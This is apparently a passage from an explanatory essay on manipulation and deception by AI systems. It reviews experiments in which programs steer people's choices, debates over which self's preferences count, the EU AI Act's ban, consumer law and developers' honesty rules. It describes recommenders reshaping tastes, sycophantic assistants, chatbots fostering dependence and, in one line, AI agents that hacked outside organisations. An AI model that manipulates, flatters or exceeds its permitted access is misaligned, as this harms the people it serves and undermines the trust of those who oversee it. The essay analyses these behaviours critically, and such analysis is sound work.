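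The method also worked in two other tasks. In a test where people had to press a key for most signals but hold back for a few, a program raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the order of the signals. In an investment game, a program won players' trust with generous repayments, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to be fair used generous early repayments to encourage investment and evened out the earnings.

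The people choosing squares wanted the same thing throughout, which was the money. They may have come to believe that the target paid better, and for the choices they actually made it probably did. Their mistake, if they made one, was about what they would have found elsewhere. Someone who knew the payment schedule would have chosen differently, so Tarsney's definition of manipulation could cover this case, but only if the program's private schedule counts as available information. (The carmaker's secret brake tests raised the same problem.)

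Apps control the timing of many small rewards, such as likes, matches and discounts, so similar techniques might work in real products. But the players had almost no other information and only pennies at stake, whereas customers can read reviews, ask friends or leave. The tactics also depended on a good model of the player. In a simulation, the program trained for human players succeeded only 55% of the time against a simple learning algorithm. A large platform, though, would have plenty of data to build such a model.

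Other influences are too faint for people to recognise as influences. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) added slight patterns to photographs to make image-recognition networks misclassify them. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people more often chose the version that the networks scored as more catlike. In one experiment they chose it 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to design the patterns chose it 85% of the time.

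Participants could look for as long as they liked, so the effect doesn't depend on a quick glance. But when the researchers asked what a photograph showed, people made few mistakes, even with stronger patterns. The patterns seem to matter mainly when people have no other basis for choosing. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a tiny bias could matter across a whole population. They also wonder whether someone could use such patterns to make a politician look more trustworthy, but they tested only which object a picture resembled.

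Newer work tries to influence particular people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images that people find ambiguous, such as something between a frog and a turtle, and tries to steer which of the two each participant sees. Adjusting the model to an individual improved its accuracy by only about 2 percent. Because the images are ambiguous, the results are also weak evidence about ordinary photographs in an advertisement or a feed.

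If such methods worked on real choices, they would be close to a pure case of hidden influence. They would fit the accounts of deceit much less well, because someone who thinks one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another isn't mistaken about anything.

### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose a year of recommendations really has changed what a viewer wants, and the viewer is happy with the result, though their earlier self might have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown one at −100 before he changes and +100 afterwards.

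If the system shows him three in a row and we count each as he rates it at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system trained on his reactions therefore gains by converting him. The total is −300 by the original Bob's standard and +300 by the later Bob's, and we can't determine from the numbers which standard to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a teacher might get a reluctant pupil to love reading, and most people would then side with the later self.

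They compare eight standards that an AI system could aim at, including these six.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Bob's early objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even sooner |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
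| That of the person they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve beyond that |
| That of one privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version's, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no system | The system may have to do nothing |

Of the other two standards, one forbids any influence on what people want, and the other has the system plan only one step ahead. Each of the eight standards either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be very useful.

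Favoring what a person wanted earlier can also be cruel. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

Philosophers have found reasons to distrust both selves. Jon Elster compared some people's desires to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If people's wants narrow to match what is available, their contentment is weak evidence that they are well off. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*, and the simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever they expected the recommender to show them had something very similar. Donald Bruckner replies that many adaptive preferences are reasonable, provided the person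 endorses them on reflection.

The earlier self's judgment can be unreliable for a different reason. L. A. Paul describes *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, which people can't fully imagine beforehand and which may change what they value. Someone who is horrified by the person they might become may just not know what that life is like. A year of watching videos is rarely that transformative, so the viewer's earlier objection probably deserves more weight than a childless person's doubts about parenthood. A companion chatbot that has become the centre of someone's life may be more comparable to parenthood.

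Another approach is to ask people how they want their tastes to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to such changes, so a recommender should learn their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, instead of avoiding all influence. For example, a person might ask a music service to help them learn to like opera. Such consent makes some cases easy to judge, but nobody asked the viewer in Shifted taste.

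### Tarsney's informed viewer

Tarsney would ask what the viewer would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. This helps because the relevant information could include how the recommender works and what it has done to other viewers. A person who learned that the recommender had given them a taste for quarrels because people who watch quarrels are easy to predict might disown the taste. Others would not mind and would keep watching.

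For those others, whether a recommendation counts as manipulative depends on when we ask. Suppose that in January the viewer would, if well informed, choose cooking videos over quarrel videos, but by December the recommender has reversed that preference. Under the definition, replacing a cooking video with a quarrel video is manipulative in January, because it moves the viewer away from what they would endorse, but not in December, because it then moves them toward what they would endorse.

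Gradual change is harder still. If each week's videos are only slightly nastier than the last, the viewer might approve of every week's selection on reflection, given their tastes by then, even though December's videos might have appalled them in January. No single recommendation is manipulative, but together the recommendations have changed the viewer's tastes in a way the viewer would once have refused.

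We could repair the definition by asking what an informed version of the person would want if the system had never influenced them. That seems better than always using the values the person had before the system began, because we would then also condemn the teacher whose reluctant pupil now loves reading, if the pupil would originally have rejected the change even when well informed. Nobody can interview that uninfluenced person, but a company could approximate the answer by keeping a random group of new users on a plain feed for a year. Researchers would then tell this group and the users on the usual feed everything known about both feeds and their effects, and ask which tastes they would rather have.

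If both groups preferred the tastes of people on the plain feed, that would be strong evidence against the recommender. If both preferred the tastes that the recommender produces, it would be hard to object, at least on behalf of the average user. But each group might well prefer its own tastes, and more information wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what is worth wanting. The best remaining test is probably whether people asked for the change, could see it happening, and could undo it. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that switching a feed off is enough to undo the change.

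## How law and developers' rules draw the line, and who is responsible

Regulators need rules that an official can apply to a product, even while philosophers disagree about whether a viewer's new taste is worth having. Developers need rules that they can train a model to follow. Most of the legal rules don't require an intention to mislead, but they do require something else, such as serious harm, an effect on a purchase, or a lack of reasonable care.

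### The EU's ban, phrase by phrase

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, bans certain uses of AI, and its point 1(a) deals with manipulation and deception. The original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. In the final text, the ban applies to an AI system if:

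1. it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
2. these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it understands each phrase of the ban in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on what the ban means.

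The Commission counts a technique as *subliminal* if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or opinions. Its examples include images flashed too briefly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. This is close to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The faint patterns that nudged people toward seeing a cat in an omelette would probably count as subliminal, but their effect is hardly large enough to be a material distortion.

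As the Commission reads the word *purposefully*, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate because its training data are full of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues warned in a paper that the guidelines cite, or because manipulative answers win good ratings. The ban can apply in both cases. It doesn't apply to "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. This comes close to the function account, because it treats a technique that a system has learned differently from one that it produced by chance. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so a company can't defend its companion app's guilt-inducing farewells just by pointing out that users can see them.

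This is a generous reading of "purposefully", and a company facing a large fine would surely contest it. The company could cite the Commission's statement that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high.

*Deceptive techniques* present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Here too, a system may learn the technique without anyone wanting it to. Hallucinations may fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. Cited error would normally fall outside the ban for this reason. This exception serves the same purpose as the error condition, but oddly, it makes whether a falsehood counts as a mere error depend partly on how careful the company was, which has nothing to do with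 what the system believes or why it produced the answer.

The *objective* can belong to the company that made the system, the company using it, or the system itself. But no objective is needed if the system has the *effect*. The Commission imagines a wellbeing chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if users could be expected to follow this advice and might have a heart attack, and the company took no suitable precautions, even though it wanted to make people healthier.

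An *informed decision* requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This resembles Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but investigators would usually consider an average member of the affected group rather than the person addressed. They can consider particular people when the manipulation is tailored to individuals, as in Selective truth.

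The requirement of *significant harm* does the most to narrow the ban. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity depends on factors such as how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people are. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent could qualify if this might lead to suicidal behaviour, but an app that is merely humanlike and engaging would not. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking would not qualify either, because the Commission thinks the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Someone who is happy smoking might disagree, and Tarsney designed his definition to keep regulators from making such judgements.

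Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness isn't such a situation, since anyone can experience it. Anyone using Article 5 against the chatbot in Caring companion would therefore usually have to rely on point 1(a) and prove that the chatbot impaired the user's decisions.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

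The EU and national authorities began enforcing these bans on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under stricter rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

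The Act's first enforcement test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It isn't about manipulation, so no court has yet tested the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

Article 5 now also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which covers realistic images of an identifiable person made without explicit consent. Such an image breaks the rule even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the ban protects people from a wrong that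 no account of deceit would cover.

### What critics think the ban misses

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the law for leaving its main terms undefined. They recommended a broad definition of subliminal techniques, and the Commission's guidelines later used almost the same one. Their definition of deception is stricter than the Commission's because it requires the system to act intentionally. They define intention by behaviour: the system must have had alternatives, predict that its action will lead to the outcome, be able to recognise that outcome, and benefit from it. The false impression must also be about the system itself, for example its goals, capabilities or knowledge.

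Franklin and colleagues' most important objection is that the law protects behaviour but not preferences. A recommender might distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, when the connection is hard to trace. They would therefore ban the material distortion of preferences as well.

The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions, so the viewer in Shifted taste gets little protection unless the new taste leads to a harmful decision. But to prove that a preference was distorted, a regulator would need to know what an undistorted one looks like. Carroll and colleagues couldn't find a fully satisfactory standard for that, even in a simple model.

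Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about chatbots that mirror their users. For example, a therapy chatbot might reflect a depressed person's mood back to them every night. No single conversation would seem significant, but over months the chatbot could make the person's condition worse. Krook acknowledges that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. Telling the person that they are talking to a machine wouldn't help much, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

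On paper, the Commission's guidelines partly address this. They mention psychological harm that builds up slowly, and they don't require the harm to appear by a particular time. But proving a violation is difficult, because investigators must show a plausible link between the chatbot's technique and the harm, and the Commission doesn't expect companies to foresee that someone will become depressed because of other events in their life. People who confide in a therapy chatbot usually have other troubles, so a company will often be able to attribute the harm to those.

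### Consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If a company aims at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

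EU consumer law is similar. The European Commission explains that a practice can be misleading if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made, and that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision.

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | EU consumer law | FTC's deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to intend it? | No | No | No |
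| Whose reaction matters? | An average member of the affected group, or sometimes one person | An average consumer | A reasonable consumer |
| What must it affect? | Any decision | A commercial decision | A choice about a product |
| How much harm is needed? | Significant harm | No minimum | No minimum |

These consumer rules are the closest the law comes to the effects account. The main difference is that Tarsney would ask what the person addressed would believe after studying the question, whereas the FTC asks how a reasonable buyer would understand the claim and compares that with the facts. The FTC's test is much easier to enforce, since nobody has to compile a file or wait a week for someone to read it. It also covers the carmaker that hides its own brake tests, because a known defect is plainly material to a buyer. But it gives less protection to people who reason in unusual ways, and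 almost none to voters, since the campaign in Selective truth isn't selling them anything.

Consumer authorities can also act on honest mistakes, without deciding whether a chatbot believed what it made up. Italy's competition authority raised the risk of hallucinations with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and accepted the company's commitments to make its warnings clearer. Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* explains that these included translating its terms into Italian, since they had been available only in English. The authority also welcomed the company's promise to take technical measures to reduce hallucinations at their source.

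The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, even if they mislead nobody. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. A companion app that uses guilt to keep people talking fits this test better than the test for deception, but the FTC would still have to show that losing one or more evenings to the app was a substantial injury.

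### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deepfakes to be labeled and chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. These rules address misleading appearances, and a company can break them without making a false statement.

California's laws have also moved away from requiring intent. A 2018 law prohibits using a bot to sell someone something or influence their vote, but only if the person using it intends to mislead them about its artificial identity. A later law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires the operator to give notice whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

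A label of this kind does not help the user in Caring companion, who already knows that the chatbot is software. It may also fail to inform some other users. Krook cites an experiment in which some people still believed that a chatbot was human after it had been identified as software, and reports evidence that labels can increase people's trust in the system.

The EU's newest guidance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), includes a more useful duty. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, an AI agent must tell the people it deals with that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This at least partly answers Danaher's question about whose motives a robot's signals serve. Someone who learns that a shopping agent works for the shop has a reason to discount its advice, though they still won't know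 which products it is promoting. Under Tarsney's proposal to disclose the prompt, they would learn that too.

### What developers forbid

Developers write their own rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, sets a stricter standard of honesty than many people follow. Claude should basically never lie, even to spare someone's feelings, or deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Mary's answer about Valentino would therefore break the rule against false impressions. This rule follows the intention account but doesn't require a false statement.

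In its constitution, Anthropic also says that Claude should not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and that it should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic adds, something has probably gone wrong. These rules draw on two rival accounts of manipulation, one that defines it as subverting people's reasoning and another that defines it as influencing them covertly. Using both is sensible because the rules are meant to prevent harm rather than define a word. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. A company that uses Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

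OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, covers much of the same ground. By default, a model should not mislead users by saying things it knows are untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should not steer them in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by leaving out certain viewpoints. OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy, which says that the factual content of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. Researchers can check whether a model follows this rule without looking inside it, but checking the rules about deliberate deception requires finding out what the model believes and intends, which is difficult.

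The two documents treat Selective truth differently from a model's own advice to a user. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive message commissioned by a campaign, and whether it should write one depends on the harm the message might do. OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a general audience but prohibits manipulation that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups. A million tailored messages could break that rule even if every sentence were true.

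These rules describe developers' aims. A model trained on them may still flatter people, and no regulator fines a developer for breaking its own constitution. But the FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deceptive. A company that advertised its assistant as honest while its own tests showed constant flattery might face the same charge. A general statement of hopes for a model is harder to enforce, though, than a specific promise.

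### When nobody meant to mislead

None of these rules makes the AI system itself responsible, and courts have little reason to. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When he sought a partial refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline was liable even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody intended to deceive Moffatt.

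The AI Act divides responsibility according to who can do something about the problem. The European Commission expects a system's provider to prevent harmful manipulation it can reasonably foresee, as far as is feasible and proportionate. A business that uses the system must not bypass its safeguards. People using it privately have no such duties under the Act, although the provider remains responsible for the system they use. If a shop's chatbot lies about kettles, the obvious party to blame is the shop if its instructions caused the lie, or the developer if the model's training did.

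What is foreseeable also changes as people learn more. In 2022, a developer could perhaps have said that nobody expected approval ratings to produce dangerous flattery. That excuse is much weaker now that OpenAI has had to withdraw its GPT-4o update and Williams and colleagues have published their experiments. This partly answers the worry that nobody can say how much care is enough with a new kind of system, because each published failure makes similar ones easier to foresee.

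Negligence still can't cover harm that no careful developer could have foreseen, and it works badly when many people each lose too little to sue. In the EU, new product liability rules will partly fill the first gap for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not savings lost in a bad business.

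### The steered route and the agreeable assistant

In Steered route, the app influences drivers without their knowing how, so the Commission might call this a subliminal or a deceptive technique. But a short detour isn't significant harm. If a million drivers each lose three minutes a day, the total is 50,000 hours a day. The Commission says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, though, so that total wouldn't bring the app under the ban.

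Consumer law is a better fit. People who open a navigation app can reasonably expect it to choose routes for their convenience, and many would change apps if they knew that advertisers influenced the routes. The FTC could treat the company's silence as a deceptive omission even if the detour costs no time, because drivers would still be misled about the service. It wouldn't matter whether a programmer wrote the rule about billboards or the app learned it from advertising revenue, because a company that rewards software for showing people advertisements should expect it to route drivers past billboards.

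The Agreeable assistant is a harder case for regulators and an easier one for developers. Its flattery is a learned habit rather than an incidental slip, and a user who puts their savings into a bad plan suffers significant harm. But the AI Act also requires that the user made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this user already liked the plan, so the company can say they would have gone ahead anyway. The second user, who gave up a plan that might have been good, would have trouble proving any loss. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company sold the assistant as a business adviser, because its readiness to agree with everyone would then be a defect that buyers would want to know about.

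OpenAI's rule, by contrast, requires no proof of loss or causation. It is enough that the assistant's verdict on the plan changed with the user's opinion. The developer can test for this before releasing the model, and one that never tried would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.
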